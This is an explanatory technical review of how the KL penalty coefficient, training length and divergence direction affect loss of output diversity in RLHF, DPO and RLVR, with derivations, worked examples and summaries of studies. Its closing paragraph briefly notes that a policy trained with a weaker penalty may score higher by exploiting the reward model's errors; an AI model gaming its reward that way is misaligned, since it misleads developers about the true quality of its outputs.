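# KL penalty strength, training duration and the loss of output diversity in preference optimization

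## What are the KL penalty and training duration, and how is output diversity measured?

Preference optimization trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's judgements, prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining and a first stage of fine-tuning, and most chat assistants have gone through some form of it. A common side effect is that the model's answers to a prompt become more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same joke. Requests to name a US state produced California 95% of the time and Texas in nearly all other cases.

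More recent models show the same pattern. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 answers to "Write a metaphor about time" from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. The paper critiques *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that 25 models' answers to much the same prompt formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues found a long tail of rarer images instead of the weaver cluster, but they do not dispute the concentration on rivers.

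Repetition of this sort could come from any stage of training or from the pretraining text, so comparing a tuned model with its untuned version helps narrow down the source. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026), an independent researcher, repeatedly sampled answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All the answers to a question fell into one cluster of similar answers on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. However, instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

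### The training methods

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the pretrained model to give those answers a higher probability. A policy is a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy in later training, meaning the fixed model that the model being trained should stay close to.

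A reward model is a second network that learns to score outputs from human comparisons. Labellers pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and developers train the network to score the preferred output higher. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one output is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so an output that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.

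Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to increase that score. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally PPO (proximal policy optimization), makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 2023. They fine-tuned the model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons.

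Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simple classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs has, in principle, the same optimum as RLHF. DPO takes less compute and is easier to run than RLHF, and many open models are trained with it.

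Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by running unit tests on generated code. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each sample against other samples for the same prompt. RLVR is not strictly preference optimization, because it uses no preference data, but some of the best recent measurements of training length and diversity come from it, and many current models are trained with both. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the open model family Olmo 3 stage by stage. Its "Think" version went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty. Findings from RLVR need some caution when applied to learned preferences, because a checker typically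 gives every correct answer the same reward, whereas a reward model ranks good answers against one another.

### The penalized objective and KL divergence

RLHF in its standard form maximizes, averaged over prompts,

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it learned from, and the penalty is supposed to maintain diversity and stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. They present the second reason as background rather than as a result. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularization, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

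KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions. For each possible output, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's probability, then average these logarithms using the policy's probabilities as weights. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is

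0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, that shift costs the policy 0.018 points of reward. At β = 0.5 it costs 0.184. Even a policy that always answered A would be only ln 2 = 0.693 nats away, so with a small β the loss of one of two good answers is cheap, and a slight edge in reward can pay for it.

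The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.511 nats, which is why Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquial term, since a true distance would be the same in both directions. The swapped figure is also the divergence of a policy that began at 90/10 and became more diverse by spreading out to 50/50. KL distance therefore measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether its answers became more or less diverse.

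There are too many possible outputs to list, so developers estimate the divergence. They sample outputs from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under the policy and the reference model, and average the difference. Log-probabilities add up across tokens, so a divergence of 0.05 nats per token is 10 nats over a 200-token answer. Per-token and per-answer figures can be compared only if the answer length is known.

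### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Researchers choose the KL coefficient β before training, and its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward score makes the same β restrain the policy half as much. A β of 0.05 is therefore equally strong in two studies only if their reward models have similar scales.

KL distance results from training and depends on β, the learning rate, the data, the reward and when training ends. Two runs with the same β can therefore finish at quite different distances. The objective has an exact optimum for each β, which is a reweighted version of the reference policy, but a finite run may not reach it.

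Training duration is measured in optimization steps, each of which updates the model's weights on a batch of data, or in epochs, which are complete passes through a dataset. The number of steps alone is a poor measure because a step at a high learning rate changes the model more. *ECHO* (2026), a study of how preference training can destroy a model's vocabulary, reports that when all weights were trainable, the onset of collapse tracked the learning rate summed over all steps so far. Based on two earlier runs, the researchers recorded a prediction that a new run would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it had collapsed by step 250.

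A round is a longer cycle in which developers sample outputs from the current model, label them, and train on the result. After the first round, the new data comes from a model that training has already changed, so any loss of diversity can carry over into that data. Developers may also replace the reference policy between rounds. Lambert notes that an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can serve as the reference. Each replacement resets the measured KL distance to zero, even though the model may already be far from where it started.

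In DPO, β works differently, because the loss contains no KL term to measure. For one pair, the loss is

−log σ( β × margin ),

where σ is the logistic function and the margin is the change in the preferred output's log-probability relative to the reference, minus the same change for the rejected output. For the loss to treat the pair as correctly ordered with 90% confidence, the margin must reach ln 9 / β, which is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore calls for a much wider gap between the two outputs, and in that sense it still loosens the tie to the reference.

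In DPO, β does not guarantee any particular KL distance. The policy generates no outputs during training, and the loss depends only on the margin, which is the change in the preferred output's log-probability minus the change in the rejected output's. The margin is 2 nats if the policy raises the preferred output by 1 and lowers the rejected one by 1, and also if it lowers them by 10 and 12. In the second case, almost all the probability of both outputs has moved to other outputs, and the loss is the same whichever outputs those are. If the data always rank one output above the other, a larger margin reduces the loss further at any β, so the final distance depends partly on when training stops.

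*ECHO* reports an extreme case with a related loss, which ranks lists of four answers instead of pairs. Within 504 steps, Llama-2-7B succeeded on every ranking metric, but 89% of the probability that training had taken from other tokens had moved to one obscure token, and nearly every sample was that token repeated. Llama-2 is an old model, but 14 of the 17 model lineages in the study, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collapsed within six times the original number of steps.

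### Measures of diversity

Researchers compute most diversity scores from a set of sampled outputs, and different scores pick up different things.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) is a measure of wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The score divides the number of distinct n-grams in the set by the number one would expect from as many uniform random draws from the vocabulary:

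EAD = U / ( V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T) ),

with U distinct n-grams, T n-grams in total and a vocabulary of size V. The usual practice is to average over n from 1 to 5. The denominator is there because a plain ratio of distinct to total n-grams favours short texts.

Sentence-embedding distance measures how much outputs differ in meaning. A separate network, often Sentence-BERT, maps each output to a vector, and the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. A score of 0 means all outputs have the same embedding. NLI diversity uses a natural language inference classifier, which predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the version Karouzos and colleagues use, 0 means the outputs entail one another, 1 means they are logically neutral, and anything higher means they contradict one another on balance.

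The Vendi score converts the same embedding similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. It is the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to 1. Sixteen outputs score 1 if they are all identical, 16 if they are wholly dissimilar, and 2 if they form two unrelated groups of eight identical outputs. The Olmo 3 base model scored about 3.4 out of 16, and the final models scored about 1.8. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, the Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the sentence-embedding distance, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm either result.

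Entropy can be calculated without embeddings if the answers can be sorted into types. It is minus the sum of p × ln p over the answer types, where p is each type's share of the answers, and its exponential is the effective number of answers. In the two-answer example, the reference has an entropy of 0.693 nats and an effective number of 2, while the trained policy has 0.325 nats and 1.38. The effective number depends on which responses are included. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 6.23 for their metaphors about time, but 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors. Among the responses that settled on one, the number was 1.86. An effective number near 2 can mean two equally common answers or one dominant answer with a scattering of others, so one also has to check each answer's share. In this case the river metaphor was dominant, with a share of 85.1%.

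Token entropy applies the same calculation to the choice of each next token. It is easy to log during training and often falls, but it is not a substitute for measuring variety among whole answers. Liu followed Zephyr, a 2023 chat model built on Mistral-7B, through its training stages. Token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, about two thirds of the base model's value. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster rose from 0.0% to 1.5% and then 4.0%.

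Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first model scores almost 100%, but the second still scores 50% because its extra samples solve no new problems. Pass@k therefore reflects variety only when it helps solve problems, and it doesn't separate that variety from skill. Measuring diversity among correct answers alone, as Karouzos and colleagues did, gives a fuller picture. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 83.4% of the fall in diversity remained after they removed the wrong answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so most of the diversity lost there was among wrong answers.

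Diversity measures can move in opposite directions, so a claim that training "reduces diversity" should name the measure. On creative-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied words but were more similar in content. Kirk and colleagues had earlier found that both scores fell in summarization while NLI diversity stayed the same.

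Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Per-input diversity is the variety among several outputs to one prompt. Kirk and colleagues measured it by sampling 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 prompts, scoring each set of 16 and averaging the scores. Across-input diversity is the variety among outputs to different prompts, which they measured by pooling one output from each of the 500 prompts. A model with a single fixed answer for every question would score zero on per-input diversity but could still score well on across-input diversity. In their experiment, RLHF lowered per-input diversity a great deal and across-input diversity much less. They took even the small drop in across-input diversity as evidence that the model tended towards one style whatever the prompt.

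### Distortions and baselines

Sampling temperature is the most obvious confound. It rescales the log-probabilities before each token is drawn, and low values favour the most likely tokens. If a policy splits 90/10 between two single-token answers, a temperature of 0.6 makes the split 97.5/2.5, while a reference model at 50/50 stays there. The gap between the two models therefore widens without any change in training. In Liu's main test, 62% of questions had a single cluster of answers at temperature 0.3 and 38% at 1.5. The clustering method mattered more, with the share at 40% when the grouping relied on shared word pairs and 79% when it relied on embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 model at 0.6 to keep the comparison matched, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0.

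Length is harder to control because RLHF models tend to write longer outputs, and most diversity scores change with length. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between their instruction-following models. They suspected this was because the metrics suit short texts, so they drew their conclusions from summarization. In Olmo 3, output length did not explain the ordering of the models.

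Low diversity is also hard to define. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so their embeddings are close even if the ideas differ. *Artificial Hivemind* treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas already exceed that threshold. More variety isn't always better, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more diverse than the data they ought to match. The natural baseline for the effect of preference optimization is the model just before that stage, because a comparison with the base model would also count diversity lost during SFT. The Think version of Olmo 3 had lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity by the end of SFT.

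### What a dose-response claim requires

The claim that diversity falls as β shrinks, or as training lengthens, describes a dose-response relation, so testing it requires measuring diversity at several values of β or several training durations. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish this relation. Its two points can show a difference, but curves of many shapes fit two points, so they cannot distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop.

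Measuring the effect of one quantity requires holding the others fixed, along with the data, the learning rate and the sampling temperature. This is not strictly possible for β and KL distance, because changing β normally changes the distance. A researcher can fix the number of steps, vary β and report the distance as an outcome, or compare runs with different β at the same KL distance. The first design measures the overall effect of β after a given number of steps, and the second measures its effect at a given distance. When comparing training durations, a checkpoint from step 500 of a 1,000-step run differs from the final model of a 500-step run, because most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end.

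Finally, each level needs repeated training runs with different random seeds. Sampling more outputs gives a more precise estimate of one trained model's diversity, but it doesn't show how a second run with the same settings would have turned out. For instance, the error bars on Kirk and colleagues' per-input scores show the spread between prompts, and they would look much the same even if the training run had produced an unusual model by chance.

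## What should happen to diversity, in theory, when the KL penalty is weakened?

The penalized objective has an exact solution, so β, the rewards and the reference policy's probabilities are enough to calculate how a weaker penalty should affect diversity. Diversity should usually fall as β shrinks, though in some cases it should rise first. The size of the fall depends on how far apart the rewards of the good answers are.

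### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt, and write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference policy and r(y) for the reward of output y. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z. Putting this expression in place of the reward makes the reference policy cancel out, and what remains is

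objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity, which also shows that a policy at a divergence of d from π* falls short of the optimum by β × d.

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two answers removes Z:

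π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β ).

The reference ratio is therefore multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward gap divided by β. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) builds its analysis on this rule. It notes that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers that were equally likely under the reference model about 10^43 times as likely as the other.

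### An example with four answers

Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. A has a reward of 1.1, B and C each have 1.0, and D, a bad answer, has 0. The optimal policies are as follows.

| β | A | B | C | D | Effective number of answers | KL distance (nats) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 3.35 | 0 | 0.95 |
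| 1 | 55.9% | 25.3% | 15.2% | 3.7% | 2.95 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 77.3% | 14.2% | 8.5% | <0.001% | 1.99 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 90.2% | 6.1% | 3.7% | <0.001% | 1.47 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | <0.001% | 1.04 | 0.66 | 1.10 |

The bad answer, D, disappears early because its reward is one point below the others. At β = 0.3, its probability is already down to 0.3%, while the effective number of answers is still 2.50. The good answers differ by only 0.1, so most of the shift from B and C to A happens at smaller β. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the policy gains just 0.02 points of reward, yet the effective number of answers falls from 1.99 to 1.04. If A's 0.1 advantage is an error in the reward model, the policy loses B and C without producing better answers.

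The KL distance grows throughout but stays below ln 2 = 0.69 nats. This limit is the same as in the earlier two-answer example because A again starts at 50%.

Repeating the procedure has the same effect as lowering β. If developers use the trained policy as the new reference and optimize the same rewards again, the exponents add, so n rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/n.

### Ties and rare answers

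If A, B and C all have a reward of 1.0 and D stays at 0, the effective number is 3.03 at β = 1 and levels off at 2.67 as β shrinks towards 0. It falls no further because the policy drops D and divides its probability among the other three in their original proportions of 50 to 25 to 15. Equal rewards like these are normal in RLVR.

Equal rewards therefore preserve any imbalance in the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one correct solution 1,000 times the probability of another, so does the optimal policy at every β, and lowering β does not make the rarer solution relatively more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that equal rewards can also produce a target concentrated on one type of answer, but this follows only when the reference probabilities are very unequal. This is often the case for long outputs, whose probabilities are products of hundreds of token probabilities.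 Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) make a related criticism in *SAGE*, arguing that the usual KL penalty in RLVR stabilizes training but also limits exploration by anchoring the policy.

A weaker penalty can increase diversity when the best answer starts out rare. Suppose the reference policy splits 90/10 between two answers and the rarer one scores 0.1 higher. The ratio rule makes them equally likely at β = 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046. As β falls to that value, the effective number of answers rises from 1.38 to 2, and below it the number falls back towards 1. GX-Chen and colleagues ran a small simulation with 100 possible tokens, in which one group of good tokens had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group had a reward of 1.0. By the formula, the preference should switch to the rarer group at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

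In all these cases, as 1/β increases, the entropy of the optimal policy changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its reward, with both the covariance and the log-probability computed under that policy. Entropy therefore falls when likelier answers tend to have higher rewards and rises when they tend to have lower ones. If rewards are unequal, a small enough β makes the highest-scoring answers the likeliest, so any rise in entropy is temporary. KL distance keeps growing as β shrinks, whether entropy rises or falls.

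### From majority views to near-certainty

The formula has an awkward consequence when people disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that has learned that 60% of people prefer A to B gives A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points. If the reference policy finds the two answers equally likely, the optimal policy gives A a share of

0.6^(1/β) / ( 0.6^(1/β) + 0.4^(1/β) ).

If 60% of labellers prefer one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy gives that answer 60% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and puts the usual range of β for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1. At the upper end of that range, the policy gives an answer preferred by 80% of labellers 99.9999% of the time. Even if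 labellers only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a trivial choice, the optimal policy will use the preferred word nearly all the time.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) helps explain the amplification by treating the reference policy as a prior, the reward as evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. A 60% preference favours A by odds of 3 to 2, and counting it as ten independent observations raises those odds to about 58 to 1. That confidence would be reasonable if there were one right answer and each vote were independent evidence for it, but less so if 40% of people simply prefer the other answer.

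In practice, labellers disagree both because their preferences differ and because they make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that some amplification may therefore help, since it works like a majority vote that filters out random errors. They cite a disagreement rate of 37% between raters in one widely used preference dataset, and much of it may be noise. The formula treats both kinds of disagreement the same way, so a β low enough to filter out labelling errors also removes minority preferences.

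Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. Without a KL penalty, even a reward model that perfectly captures a 51% to 49% split leads to a policy that always gives the majority answer. With the penalty, the policy is also biased toward answers the reference policy already favors. For example, if 70% of people prefer A and the reference policy gives A 90% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and 9 to 1. At β = 1, where the exponent doesn't amplify preferences, these multiply to 21 to 1, so the trained policy gives A about 95% of the time.

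### Is the KL penalty the cause?

Researchers who agree on the formula disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward and treats the penalty as counteracting the loss. The second account fits the four-answer example better, because removing the penalty leaves only A and strengthening it brings B and C back. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the KL penalty is a clumsy way to preserve diversity, because it does so only by making the policy imitate the reference policy.

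*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, the optimal policy assigns some probability to every answer the reference policy could give, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but its definition of collapse is too narrow to be useful here. At β = 0.02, answer D in the example still has a probability of about 3 × 10^−25, so a user would never see it. Even B and C together would appear only about once in 190 samples.

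Slocum and colleagues' own remedy starts from the fact that KL divergence is a difference of two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = cross-entropy of π relative to π_ref − entropy of π.

The cross-entropy is low when the policy's outputs are ones that the reference policy finds likely. Standard training gives both terms the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning, as they call their method, gives the entropy a separate weight α, and the optimum becomes

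π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp( r(y)/α ).

Setting α = β gives the standard formula. At α = 1 the method no longer amplifies majorities, so a 60% preference gets a 60% share if the reference policy is neutral. In the four-answer example, with β at 0.05, raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 increases the effective number of answers from 1.47 to 2.32, while D stays at about 0.0005%. Raising both weights to 0.1 would give only 1.99, because the reference policy's preference for A would count in full.

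For a fixed β, a larger α affects the optimum in the same way as raising the sampling temperature over whole answers. This brings the answers' probabilities closer together without changing their ranking, whereas ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time and can change which complete answer is most likely. Xiao and colleagues arrived at a similar remedy by asking which penalty would make the policy reproduce the reward model's preference shares exactly. They found that it had to be an entropy term, apart from some less relevant additions, and that replacing KL with another divergence from the same family did not remove the bias.

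Both groups tested their methods on models that are now old. Xiao and colleagues measured the divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. Their method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so most of the gap remained.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on chat preferences for 5,000 steps with a DPO-style loss. They kept β at 0.1, varied α/β from 1 to 11, and compared the results with ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures. Their models offered the better trade-off on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. When they also allowed DPO to use samplers that discard unlikely tokens, their method was better on six of the nine. Quality still declined at high α, but the text stayed mostly readable, whereas DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced many non-words.

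Their mathematics test shows when the extra variety is useful. They drew 128 solutions per problem from a Mistral-7B model and measured pass@k.

| GSM8K school mathematics problems | DPO | DPO at temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1 sample | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 samples | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Medium, 1 sample | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium, 128 samples | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |

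Greater diversity helped on hard problems when there were many attempts, but it lowered accuracy on medium ones even with 128 attempts. On the hard problems, the advantage became inconsistent once both methods used min-p, a sampler that drops tokens far less likely than the top candidate. DPO then did best on GSM8K, and the new method did best on the harder MATH. These experiments support a separate entropy weight, but they do not measure the effect of the KL coefficient, β, because it was the same in every comparison.

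### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions. Textbooks, including Lambert's, associate forward KL with "mode covering" and reverse KL with "mode seeking", where a mode is a peak in the distribution, such as one type of good answer. Switching the penalty to forward KL therefore seems an obvious way to keep more types of answer.

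GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't carry over to language models. It comes from cases like fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The curve cannot match both, so the direction of the divergence determines whether the best fit covers one peak or spreads across both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so minimizing the divergence in either direction gives the target itself. Diversity therefore depends on whether the target is diverse, which the penalty only partly determines.

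With a forward KL penalty, the optimal policy has a different form:

π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula assumes that the reference policy can already produce a top-scoring answer.) Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. In the original four-answer example, the effective number is 2.13 at β = 0.1, 1.38 at β = 0.02 and 1.03 at β = 0.001. The policy still ends up with A alone, but it gets there more slowly than under reverse KL, where the number was already 1.04 at β = 0.02. The shares of the lesser answers eventually shrink in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

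*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026), however, concludes that a well-chosen divergence can make RLVR models more diverse. A forward penalty preserves more variety in the example at equal β, so the choice can matter at the settings people use even if both penalties have the same limit as β approaches zero. But equal β does not mean equal strength, and a fairer comparison would match the two policies on expected reward. Not everyone wants more coverage. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the DPO penalty more mode-seeking in the hope of better performance.

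### Changing the rewards instead

If the target is the problem, one can choose rewards that give a better target. By the ratio rule, two answers are equally likely under the optimal policy when the rarer one has a reward advantage of exactly β × ln(reference ratio). GX-Chen and colleagues turn this condition into a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the algorithm treats every answer whose reward passes a threshold as good, and takes the good answer that the reference policy finds likeliest as an anchor. It then gives every good answer y the reward

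r(anchor) + β × ln( π_ref(anchor) / π_ref(y) )

and leaves the other rewards alone.

With a threshold of 1.0 and β = 0.05, the anchor in the four-answer example is A. The reward of B becomes 1.135 and that of C becomes 1.160, while A keeps its 1.1. The optimal policy then gives each of these three answers a probability of one third, so the effective number of answers is 3.00. But the method ignores any difference in quality above the threshold, and expected reward on the original scale is 1.03, compared with 1.09 for the standard optimum at this β.

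The clearest test was a toy task in which Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs across the β values tried ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still learned the format.

Results on open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and sampled ten answers to each test prompt. The average number of distinct answers was 4.01 for the untrained model, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, a related algorithm. It was 4.14 after MARA with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL. The standard errors were around 0.25, so only the forward-KL result stands out much from the noise. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 in the untrained model to between 0.186 and 0.193 under every method, and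 was lowest under MARA with reverse KL. Both versions of MARA scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on a second reward model that was not used in training. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found somewhat more high-scoring molecules on average, but broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

### The limit of the theory

These formulas describe a fully converged policy that can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts and is trained on a limited number of samples for a finite number of steps. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls such convergence results "only suggestive" of behaviour in practice.

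A policy from a run that stops early may keep much more variety than the optimal policy. In the four-answer example at β = 0.02, a policy that had only dropped D would have 76% of the available improvement in the objective, with an effective number of 2.67. The remaining 24% comes from dropping B and C as well. Xiao and colleagues add that stopping early cannot remove the bias entirely, because the policy is still moving towards a biased target.

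Real training can also lose more variety than the formula predicts. In the task of choosing 1 or 2, both numbers had the same reward, so the optimal policy should have kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the runs that collapsed settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but the others settled on 2. Since these runs started from the same model, they cannot all have reached the same optimum. A plausible explanation is that one number came up more often in the early batches by chance, so training reinforced it more often, and the weak penalty did little to restore the balance.

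DPO's optimum matches the formula only if the data show how divided people are over each pair of answers. When a pair has a single verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the answers widens, so the losing answer's probability goes to zero at the optimum whatever the value of β. A network that generalizes across prompts will not fit every label that closely.

The theory predicts least about diversity when there is no KL penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their reference proportions as β approaches zero. At exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whether it puts all its probability on one solution or spreads it over hundreds. The starting model, the algorithm and the length of the run then determine how much diversity survives.

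## Do experiments find that a stronger KL penalty preserves diversity?

Few experiments have varied β and measured diversity at each value, and their results conflict. A sweep from 2023 and a smaller comparison from 2025 agree with the theory that a larger β usually preserves diversity. But Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β made summaries more alike.

### Two experiments in which a stronger penalty helped

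*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain et al., 2023) tested a simpler substitute for PPO on LLaMA-7B. The model writes several answers to a question, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on it as if it were a human demonstration. A KL penalty with weight β limits how far the model drifts from the original. In two runs that differed only in β, the run with no penalty reached the highest reward, but its answers became very similar to one another. At β = 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower and the answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's.

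The researchers also swept β from 0 to 0.5, combining the results of five random seeds because individual runs varied. They ran the sweep from plain LLaMA-7B and again from a version fine-tuned on 12,379 instruction examples. A wider range of β values gave both high reward and low similarity with the instruction-tuned version than with plain LLaMA-7B.

Mukobi and colleagues measured similarity with METEOR, a score that normally compares a machine translation with a reference translation. They applied it to pairs of answers from the same test dataset, so it mostly compared answers to different questions. It can therefore detect a model that repeats itself across questions. Some of their models did this, adding irrelevant platitudes to every answer or claiming to work in technical support at a large company. But the score is weak evidence of whether a model still has several different answers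 to one question.

The value of 0.35 is also not comparable with β in RLHF. SuperHF uses forward KL, and it weighs the penalty against a supervised loss instead of a reward. If q is the distribution of the selected answers, the loss is

KL(q ‖ π) + β × KL(π_ref ‖ π),

and the policy that minimizes it is a simple mixture:

π = ( q + β × π_ref ) / ( 1 + β ).

At β = 0.35, the mixture is 74% selected answers and 26% original model, so every answer keeps at least about a quarter of its original probability. At β = 0, only the selected answers remain. The mixture is an idealization, because in practice the loss applies to one token at a time and the selected answers change at every step. But it shows why this penalty could preserve variety better than the standard one, under which the probability of a slightly worse answer shrinks exponentially as β falls.

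In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2B using PPO with the standard KL penalty at β = 0.05 and β = 0.075. The larger value gave more diverse outputs and a lower reward-model score. They measured per-input diversity by sampling ten outputs at temperature 1 for each of 2,000 prompts. They scored diversity of wording with distinct n-grams, EAD and Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between outputs, and diversity of meaning with Sentence-BERT.

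The paper presents this two-point comparison as a bar chart, without exact values or repeated seeds. The fall in reward is also hard to interpret, because the reward model that scored the policies was also used to train them. A policy trained with a weaker penalty may score higher partly because it has learned to exploit that model's errors.

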